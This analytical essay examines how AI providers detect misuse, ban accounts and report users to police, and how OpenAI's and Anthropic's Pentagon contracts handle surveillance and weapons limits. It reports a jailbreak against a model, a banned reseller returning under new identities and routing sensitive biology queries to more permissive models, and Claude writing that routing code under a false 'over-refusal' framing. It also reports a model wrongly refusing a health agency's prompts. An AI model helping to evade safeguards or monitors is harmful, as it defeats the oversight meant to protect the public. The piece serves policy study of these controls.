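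Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lower reporting thresholds. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he accepts that a report would have been better in hindsight, but thinks OpenAI should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He argues that if the standard is too low, people could face police investigations over private writing, and the same duty would logically extend to email and stored documents. He wants companies to publish their criteria and the number of reports they make. The civil-liberties group JCCF (2026) goes further and warns that proposals made after the shooting could bring Canadians' private conversations with AI under state surveillance. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* favours voluntary standards developed with police and health professionals.

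Canada's government has proposed something fairly close to Geist's position. Bill C-34 would require services to describe how they escalate serious risks to the police and disclose how often they do so, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, says a new regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one.

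Since at least April 2026, OpenAI's criteria for alerting the police have no longer required a user to mention a target, a method and a time. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many of these referrals led to arrests or charges. Outsiders cannot judge whether the new threshold is too low without knowing how many referrals proved unfounded.

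One of the cases OpenAI cited involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in detention. He denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators lacked some of the context that OpenAI's own reviewers use.

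Reporting duties are easier to apply when the material itself is illegal. US law requires companies to report apparent images of child sexual abuse, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. It keeps suspect images for manual review, even from customers whose data it otherwise does not retain. By contrast, the legality of a program that maps phones depends on who uses it and why.

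In surveillance cases, the police may themselves be the offenders. Anthropic linked several of the accounts it banned to Chinese police and state security bodies, so a report to the local authorities would have gone to the people running the operation. A mistaken report could be much worse if a trigger flagged an exiled dissident who was documenting arrests and one government passed the report to another, as happened in the Brazilian case, because it could expose the dissident to the state looking for them. Anthropic shares intelligence from its investigations with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", so the company chooses who receives it.

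The case for monitoring is that it can protect people who never agreed to have AI used against them. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude throughout its operations. The group took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and copied conversations while suppressing the read receipts that might have alerted the owners. It also gained access to people's live camera streams. A customer whose account is closed by mistake knows about it and can appeal, but the people in those conversations had no way to object to the use of Claude against them. A provider that kept no records and linked no sessions would protect the group's privacy along with everyone else's.

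That is a good argument for letting providers look for such operations, even if their customers lose some privacy, but a much weaker one for sending more names to the police, since a provider can close a spy's account without telling any government who its other users are.

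## What a flag or a halt achieves

Closing a spy's account is one of the stronger responses a provider has. Milder responses are easier to undo and do less harm when the trigger is wrong, but they also do less to stop a real offender.

### From a silent flag to a withdrawn service

The speeds in this table are approximate, because providers rarely publish them.

| Response | Speed | Can the provider undo it? | Cost of a mistake |
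|---|---|---|---|
| Silent flag | Immediate, though a review may take days | Yes | A reviewer's time and some of the customer's privacy |
| Request for identity or purpose | Minutes to days | Yes, once the customer answers | Delay, and exposure for people who rely on a pseudonym |
| Switch to a weaker model | Immediate | Yes | A poorer answer |
| Blocked request | Immediate | Yes | A lost answer, or an agent that stops halfway through a job |
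| Banned account | Immediate once decided | Partly, through an appeal | Loss of a tool that the customer may need every day |
| Withdrawn service | Hours to weeks | Partly, since customers may have left | Disruption for a whole organisation, or for every user |

A silent flag leaves the service unchanged, so the customer has no reason to switch accounts during an investigation. Secretly making the service worse is riskier. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it covertly limited the model's use for AI research. Fortune (2026) reported a major backlash within hours, and the company reversed the policy. People who don't know about a restriction can't appeal it, and they may blame their own work for the poor results.

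Identity checks give honest customers a way to clear themselves. If Anthropic detects signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. The company now relies more on such checks in biology. Its classifiers largely let through two researchers who were redesigning toxins, because the work could have led to medicines as easily as to poisons. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its strongest biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. Work on drone guidance and phone tracking can also serve either harmless or harmful ends, so the same argument probably applies there.

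Fable 5 also launched with a visible restriction. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags as well as mistakes, so it is not a false-positive rate.

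Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that users can return to Fable at any time, although the same message may trigger the classifier again. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the user didn't write can cause a switch. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests on some topics even when it blocks them before Claude answers, so honest customers can also be charged. Conventional weapons and surveillance are not on the list of topics that lead to a switch.

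A user whose request is blocked outright gets no substitute answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the example of attempts to extract the model's private reasoning. The company is trying to reduce mistaken interventions by considering how much it trusts each account, which is another way of combining activity with content.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. Customers filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals and 0.4% of the number of bans.

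Neither percentage measures how often the company was wrong. Many banned accounts probably belonged to resellers who create them by the thousand and never appeal, while some honest customers may not have bothered to appeal. The totals also cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from an unsupported country. Anthropic still lets people with banned personal accounts log in to export their data.

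A company can withdraw a service from one large customer, as Microsoft partly did with Israel's defence ministry, or from everyone. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, in June 2026. It restored Fable 5 in July with a classifier that blocked a reported technique for getting around the model's safeguards. The technique had led Fable to demonstrate how to exploit a software flaw, but Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Withdrawing Fable for that demonstration alone would have inconvenienced all its users, while anyone who wanted the demonstration could still have got it from another model.

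### What the bans accomplished

A ban is most useful before a system is finished. The S2T platform, which sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by politics, was still a pilot when Anthropic caught it. The operator had prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts, and Anthropic found no evidence that S2T had used the later stages of its system on real people. In Mali, by contrast, the ban ended the consultant's design work, but the installed platform kept running on local models. The Yemeni missile engineers had already built simulation tools that worked offline.

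A ban can also cut a customer off from a skill they lack themselves. One Chinese operator, who spoke no Arabic, tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur units in Syria's new army. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and checked whether the deception was convincing. It declined to help with covert interrogation but helped with most of the rest of the operation. Without a model, the operator would have needed an interpreter who was willing to join a secret operation.

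Organisations that have replaced staff with AI may be even more dependent. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts. A single office now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Losing the assistant would presumably hurt such an office more than one that still employed its analysts, at least until the office connected another model.

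Providers seldom learn whether a flag or halt stopped the activity. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), the company could not tell whether any Chinese government body had used the surveillance tools that its banned users were planning. In a rare exception, OpenAI learned that the campaign against Sanae Takaichi had gone ahead, but only because the user whose request ChatGPT had refused came back and asked it to edit a report. Refusing the request but leaving the account open therefore gave OpenAI more information than an immediate ban would have.

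### Returning users and shared warnings

In another case, in May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts connected with a platform that resold AI models to virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable. Some of the virologists were associated with military institutions. Anthropic could see what happened after the ban because the operator returned within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities.

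The operator also changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. A software test failed if any such question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator described the change as a fix for a model that refused too often.

Large organisations can prepare replacement accounts in advance. Anthropic found that people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba were using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. OpenAI also describes a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that came back and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

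Companies can make it harder for an operator to return by sharing indicators that identify the operation, such as usernames, web domains and network addresses. Anthropic found the political posts in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI about someone who had resumed forbidden activity on OpenAI's service. In its weapons cases, Anthropic shared its findings with other companies whose platforms the same people were using. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind the virology platform, so the operator had to replace those networks as well as its Claude accounts.

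However, an indicator may identify a relay rather than a customer. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Another relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for virus research. Cutting off a relay is reasonable when it exists to evade the provider's rules, but another company can learn very little from the address about who was building a weapon. If several companies acted on the same mistaken warning, an honest customer could lose access to all of their services at once and have to appeal to each company separately.

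### Models outside a provider's reach

A provider's trigger works because every request must pass through computers that the provider controls. An open-weight model runs on machines outside its developer's control, so the developer receives no prompts and has no account to close. Separate classifiers and account records stay on the developer's servers. The model may still refuse some requests, because its training to refuse is part of the parameters, but the user can retrain it to comply. Cloud bills and chip locks would also do little against a security service that owns ordinary hardware.

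Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, creates a further gap. Anthropic warns that a model distilled from Claude can acquire dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. The company that trains it may then publish the parameters for anyone to use.

Anthropic discovered that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, was secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as Kimi's. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek did much the same with requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau. Anthropic could therefore observe surveillance work by people who had deliberately chosen a Chinese model. If Anthropic blocked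 the forwarded requests, it would no longer see this work, and the Chinese model would probably answer the customers instead.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that policies built around large models would miss much military AI, because militaries can use smaller, single-purpose systems and outsiders can copy a hosted model by studying its answers. They also thought that personal data in a model's training material could help it find people, and wanted developers to remove such data.

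### How good is the alternative?

If open-weight models were much worse than hosted ones, losing access to a hosted model would be a serious setback. Anthropic compared the two in tests it published in September 2026. One test required models to identify where 6,000 Flickr photographs were taken, using only the images and what they had learned in training. Another required them to estimate where 1,697 people lived from a week of each person's tweets, with a search tool.

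In the drone tests, each model wrote flight software, tried it in a simulator, studied the result and revised the code. The strike test had nine difficulty levels and gave each model 540 launches in total. The table compares Kimi K3 with whichever Claude model did best on each measure.

| Test | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: median error | 37 km | 385 km |
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 16.7% |
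| Homes located from tweets: median error | 20.1 km | 26.4 km |
| Drone hits a parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 15% |
| Drone hits, all nine levels | 20% | 1.6% |
| Flights dropping weights within 5 m of a still target | Nearly 100% | 83% |
| The same with a target moving at about 3 m a second | 77% | 53% |

Judged by median error, Kimi looks about ten times worse at locating photographs, but even an error of 37 kilometres is too large to find someone's home. The share of photographs placed within one kilometre matters more to someone hunting a person, and the best Claude model's share was only about 1.4 times Kimi's. Kimi came close to Claude with tweets too. It matched the leading models at linking social media accounts to one another when the evidence was easy or moderately hard to read, but fell behind when the people in the test covered their tracks better.

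Kimi did much worse with drones. It could fly a route when satellite navigation worked, but finished more than 100 metres from the destination when someone jammed or falsified the signal. Claude Opus 5 usually finished within 15 to 20 metres of it when the signal disappeared. All the models failed the hardest strike and navigation tests.

These results also show that a model considered weaker can do better at some tasks. Opus 5 hit its target in 20% of all launches in the strike test, compared with 10% for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. Switching a drone engineer from Fable 5 to Opus 5 might therefore improve the engineer's software, so a provider that wants to stop such work has to block it.

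The text test casts some doubt on the remedy in *Mind the Gap*, which is to remove personal data from training. When Anthropic gave models only the pseudonyms of 185 users from the collection, none could identify where those users lived, so the models had not simply memorised the answers. Of the 135 people whom at least one model placed within a kilometre of home, 95 had mentioned a place such as a street, venue or college dormitory. Another 17 had revealed where they lived through dialect, local events or sports teams. Removing personal data from training would not prevent a model from working out where people live from posts that a user supplies.

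The tests have important limits. The drones and their surroundings were simulated, with graphics much simpler than real camera footage, and nobody tried the software on physical hardware. The tweets dated from 2010. A model generated the social media accounts, and its phrasing was often repetitive. Anthropic did not measure how much any model would help a real intelligence officer or engineer.

However, the models did the drone tasks without internet access or human help, so Anthropic treats those scores as a minimum and expects that a person could correct many of the weaker models' mistakes. Kimi K3 was the newest open-weight model in the tests. Developers of both open-weight and hosted models have released new versions since September, so the gap may have changed.

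### Delay or displacement

Triggers might slow serious offenders down, or they might merely drive them to models that nobody monitors while honest customers put up with the false alarms. The balance depends on how much work remains and how good the replacement is. Suppose a project needs R more months with the best hosted model, and its developer would work at a fraction s of that speed with another one. A ban then causes a delay of:

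delay = R × (1/s − 1)

If the replacement halves the developer's speed, a project with ten months of work left is delayed by ten months, and one with a month left is delayed by one month. A finished platform like Mali's is not delayed at all. If the replacement is nearly as good (s = 0.9), a project with ten months left is delayed by only about one month. A customer who can open a new account, as the virology reseller did, loses only the time that takes.

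The drone results suggest that s could be low for difficult guidance software, so an early block could be quite valuable. For surveillance, s is probably much closer to 1. Kimi was nearly as good as Claude at several surveillance tasks, and the remaining tasks are mostly ordinary database work. If the reports that OpenAI's user wanted edited are accurate, Chinese security staff already run much of their monitoring on local models.

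Safeguards that push users to another model can still be useful if that model is weaker and the provider monitors it too. A researcher working on bird flu sent Claude thousands of messages over several weeks, but classifiers on the stronger models confined the dangerous part of the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these gave much less help than its best models would have. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, abandoned an attempt to copy Fable's hacking abilities after the safeguards spoiled its results. It then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker. Zhipu lost the use of one model, but a provider's strictest safeguard protects little if a comparable model has a looser one.

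Honest customers cannot switch accounts or providers as easily as customers who plan to evade a ban. A hospital or a small engineering firm may have approved only one provider, and it has no reason to keep spare accounts. A mistaken ban may therefore disrupt honest customers the most.

Early blocks make more sense for specialised weapons work, where a blocked customer's alternatives are worst, than for suspected surveillance, which calls for more patience. A silent flag gives investigators time to find linked accounts and warn other companies before the customer leaves, but the model keeps helping the customer in the meantime. In the Syrian case, another week of observation might have revealed more of the network, but might also have given the operator time to recruit an informant.

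## When the customer is a government

A provider can close an account if it discovers that the customer is a secret police bureau, but it has no such simple option when the customer is a defence ministry whose contract permits military work. The ministry's name, its vocabulary and its interest in missiles no longer suggest misuse. A trigger must find the few uses the contract forbids among much similar permitted work, and classifiers raise most of their false alarms on permitted uses that resemble forbidden ones.

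In early 2026 the Pentagon negotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic over almost the same limits. OpenAI signed, and said it could check for itself whether the military kept to them. Anthropic could not reach an agreement, and the government then tried to ban its products, partly because officials feared the company might switch them off during an operation.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI's agreement, reached on 27 February 2026, covers classified networks, the closed computer systems the government uses for secrets. OpenAI names three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract wording OpenAI published is looser than this list. For example, it bans independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control.

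OpenAI relies on technical safeguards as well as the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, so the military cannot copy one onto a drone. OpenAI runs a "safety stack" of safeguards around the model and keeps full discretion over it. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the military. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, chief executive Sam Altman told staff he also wanted the freedom to strengthen the monitoring as the company learned from real use.

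Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers and policy experts criticized the deal. On 2 March, OpenAI announced extra wording that bars the military from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including with personal data it buys. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

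OpenAI argues that this protects its limits better than a usage policy alone, which it says other companies have relied on. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government violated its terms. The contract also refers to surveillance and weapons law as it stands today, so a later change in the law should not loosen the limits. These are reasonable points, but OpenAI has not published what the classifiers look for, how often they are wrong or what happens when one is triggered.

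### Whose data is it?

To enforce the surveillance clause, a classifier would first have to recognise data about US persons. In surveillance law the term covers citizens and permanent residents, wherever they are.

Suppose an analyst gives the model a table of phone identifiers, times and coordinates. A classifier could flag the table if the coordinates are in Ohio, because most of the phones probably belong to Americans. A table from Beirut might include a few American reporters and aid workers, but nothing in it would distinguish them from their neighbours. Names and languages, where the data includes them, are poor evidence of nationality, and the analyst could remove the names before using the model and restore them afterwards.

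The classifier could be more accurate if it checked each phone against a register of citizens. But the provider would need access to the register, and the check would itself involve identifying Americans from their movements. It would be easier to treat everyone inside the United States as a US person and everyone abroad as a foreigner, but this cruder rule would miss surveillance of Americans abroad and raise false alarms about surveillance of foreign spies in Washington.

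Even a perfect test of nationality would protect only Americans. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, points out that both companies objected only to mass surveillance of Americans, not to mass surveillance in general. US law expressly authorises intercepting the communications of foreigners abroad. A trigger that followed the contract would have to allow an operation like the Israeli phone archive on Microsoft's cloud if the people recorded were not American.

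### When does monitoring become "mass"?

OpenAI's red line concerns mass surveillance, but the published contract does not specify how many people, records or days make surveillance "mass". Even with a threshold, a classifier that reads one request at a time could not detect when it had been crossed, so the provider would have to keep a running total across analysts and sessions.

The total could still be badly wrong. Suppose an ordinary database program searches the movements of five million people, picks out the 40 who visited a certain mosque and sends only their records to the model. The model's logs would record an inquiry into 40 people, because most of the surveillance would have happened before the data reached OpenAI's system.

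The March wording partly avoids this problem because it covers any domestic surveillance, not just mass surveillance, but it requires a judgement about intent. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) focuses on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", and recalls a Senate exchange from March 2013. Asked whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, answered "No, sir", then "Not wittingly". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden soon showed that the NSA did collect such data. The government has long argued that it may lawfully collect Americans' data while spying on foreigners.

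AI agents make intent harder to judge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the Pentagon that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. For example, an analyst might ask an agent to map a foreign suspect's contacts and receive files on 200 Americans. The clause against deliberate tracking might not apply, because nobody meant to track them. A classifier could still flag the files for somebody to delete.

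The clause may also prohibit too much. If the army investigates a soldier for selling secrets, it deliberately monitors a US person. Hardly anyone would call this mass surveillance, but a classifier that followed the published wording literally would flag it.

### Did a person approve the strike?

The limit on weapons depends on human review, which usually happens outside the model. Suppose a model ranks 50 possible targets. An officer may study each one for an hour, or another program may pass the list straight to a weapon. The request and the answer could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, a monitor would need a record of who approved each target, when, and what evidence they examined. OpenAI could check such a record only if the military connected its approval system to OpenAI's systems.

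Keeping the model in the cloud rules out some weapons, because a missile that has lost its radio link cannot reach a data centre. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. But a hosted model could choose a target, and simpler software could then fly the weapon to it. In the Vals AI tests, models marked and ranked targets in satellite images without controlling any aircraft.

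Formal approval can also mean little in practice. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the United States credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in its war with Iran. They also cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target. At that pace, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours, whereas spending 15 minutes on each would take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts.

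The time between each recommendation and its approval would be a useful activity-level signal here. A monitor that recorded only this could flag an officer who approved 1,000 targets in an afternoon, without access to any secret intelligence. It would not show whether a slower officer had thought carefully or just been away. And a 20-second approval might satisfy the contract, because the published wording requires human control where existing rules do and does not specify how long a person must spend.

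Shoker and Dorsey, one of whom used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, consider the red lines a low bar. They argue that attention to fully autonomous weapons distracts from the tools that already help people choose targets. Even a classifier that caught every fully autonomous weapon would not have prevented strikes that an officer approved too quickly.

### Buying data instead of collecting it

Surveillance is hardest for a trigger to catch when every step is legal, as when the government buys Americans' location and browsing records. The Intercept cites a declassified 2022 intelligence report on such purchases, including by the Defense Department. The Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' location records without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. When a user on X asked whether the new contract would let the Pentagon analyse this kind of data at scale, OpenAI's head of national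 security, Katrina Mulligan, replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so, a claim contradicted by the Pentagon's own past purchases.

The argument that lawful analysis can amount to mass surveillance depends on how much human labour the analysis takes. A phone that is at one house every night and one office every day is easy to link to a person. Browsing records can then suggest the person's religion or illness, and other phones nearby can suggest who their friends are. An analyst who spent one working day on each person would need almost 4,000 years to cover a million people. An AI system could run thousands of these inquiries at once. The limit on this kind of surveillance used to be largely practical, and existing law does not replace it.

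The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) makes this point about combining datasets that the government obtained legally, and calls lawfulness a "floor" that is a poor measure of whether civil liberties have enough protection. Patel's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) likewise warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026) summarises researcher Wolfie Christl's comment that opaque and often dysfunctional AI systems can magnify the harm from purchased data.

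A trigger that checked only for illegal surveillance would miss all this. OpenAI's March wording is better because it mentions commercially acquired data, and a classifier could check for columns typical of a data broker's file. But the clause again covers only "deliberate" tracking and does not define "surveillance". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would apply the word to files on private citizens that a model compiled from federal and commercial databases. (Anthropic partly funds a political group that Carson co-founded.) If he is right, OpenAI would have to tell the Pentagon that it had misread their contract.

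### What outsiders can check

The Intercept's main objection was that the public should not "expect any proof". OpenAI had released only parts of the contract, and neither it nor the Pentagon would provide the rest. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said only publishing the contract would settle what it meant.

In September The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it, so outsiders cannot tell who may see an alert or whether OpenAI may stop anything. The documents show that OpenAI's engineers can work within combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

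Some secrecy is unavoidable, because foreign intelligence services would like to know what American analysts ask. But the government could release error rates, the number of alerts and the number of confirmed violations without revealing an operation.

The cleared staff are probably the most valuable safeguard, because they can ask an analyst what a search was for. But they could have a large number of flags to review. The department has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. If 100,000 of them sent 20 requests a day and a classifier flagged one request in 1,000, it would raise 2,000 flags a day. At 15 minutes per flag, that would require about 63 full-time cleared reviewers. OpenAI has not published how many cleared reviewers it has. According to The Intercept's March article, Altman also told employees that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have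 ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology. Reviewers could therefore find a violation and still depend on the department to stop it, unless OpenAI was willing to end the contract.

### Anthropic's limits and its lack of a switch

Anthropic had supplied the military for longer. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a safeguard on Claude Gov assigns and records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores.

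Anthropic also cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Each new version is a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving it. Anthropic's usage policy was therefore a contractual promise that the company could not enforce by technical means.

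| | OpenAI's classified service | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the safeguards | OpenAI, in the cloud | They run with the model on government systems |
| What the provider sees | Enough to verify its limits, according to OpenAI | Neither the prompts nor their risk scores |
| Can the provider change safeguards after delivery? | Yes, it can update the classifiers | No, except by supplying a new model |
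| Can the provider stop a single use? | OpenAI has not said | No |

In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept two. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was inadequate for mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March the department formally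 designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the justification, arguing that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He later added that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. An officer under missile attack could not wait for a company to return a call. But the limit was contractual, and Anthropic could not have stopped an officer who went ahead without an exception.

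### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had made them under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. In her view, a supplier that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that description. She left the department free to choose another supplier.

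By then the government had changed its argument. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the danger from new versions, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". The government still feared that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgements into a future model.

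A federal appeals court in Washington considered the other designation, and in April it refused to suspend the order while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the court also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

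On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk. It found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was dangerous, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

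The majority's concern has some basis, because a developer can shape what a model will refuse even if it has no access to the model later. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Nobody suggested sabotage, but a similar refusal could be dangerous in a military operation, and tests before deployment might not reveal it. However, the same is true of every AI developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the main difference.

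If the ruling means that a supplier's influence over a model can count as a security risk, OpenAI's arrangement should worry the department more than Claude Gov did, because OpenAI runs the safeguards and can update them at any time. The department evidently trusts OpenAI, but the next administration might not. CCIA, a technology industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what will make them a risk. A cautious supplier might decide it is safest not to have a monitoring system.

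On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He based his prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

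### "Any lawful use" and control of the filters

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its contracts for AI services, not only Anthropic's. OpenAI, Google and xAI soon agreed to supply their models for classified networks.

A contract that allows any lawful use changes what a trigger has to detect. The provider normally decides what its usage policy forbids, but under such a contract only illegal uses are violations, and the customer's own lawyers decide what is legal, sometimes in secret. If a classifier correctly flagged an agency for analysing the movements of a million Americans, the agency could reply that its lawyers had approved the work, and the provider would not have found a breach.

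Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a company supplies an essential system but reserves control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be certain that the system will work. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, usually a critic of military AI, is also uneasy about leaving such decisions to companies. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), she argues that the state is ultimately responsible for choices about targeting and guardrails. Their agreement weakens the case for giving a company the final decision, but it does not rule out checks on the armed forces by outsiders.

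The same article covers draft wording that asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the phrase was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The corresponding passage in the classified contract is blacked out, so outsiders cannot compare it with the draft.

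A model that refuses fewer requests can still be monitored. It could answer every request while a separate classifier records the suspicious ones, which would suit a customer that cannot tolerate interruptions. Control over the classifier matters more than the number of refusals, because a customer that can raise the classifier's threshold can reduce alerts to almost none without switching it off. OpenAI says it keeps this control. The documents released so far on the Google and xAI agreements contain no oversight section, although The Intercept was still waiting for the companies' classified contracts.

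### Stopping an operation, or having no check

A mistaken halt could do far more harm in war than in an office. For example, a ship's crew might use a model to combine radar reports during a missile attack. If a classifier wrongly flags this as autonomous weapons use and the model stops for a minute, people may die. If a wrongful halt would kill as many people as a rightful one would save, more than half of a trigger's halts would have to be correct for it to do more good than harm. Violations are probably so rare that few triggers would come close to that rate.

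Even a planned withdrawal is slow. The Pentagon gave its units up to 180 days to remove Claude. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US command responsible for the Middle East used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. Most governments would refuse to let a provider have the power to cut them off immediately, and the Defense Production Act might let the US government overrule a provider that tried.

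The opposite danger is that nobody notices a grave mistake. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the American strike on the Iranian school, he said he did not know. Checks inside the Pentagon have also weakened. Shoker and Dorsey report that its centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025.

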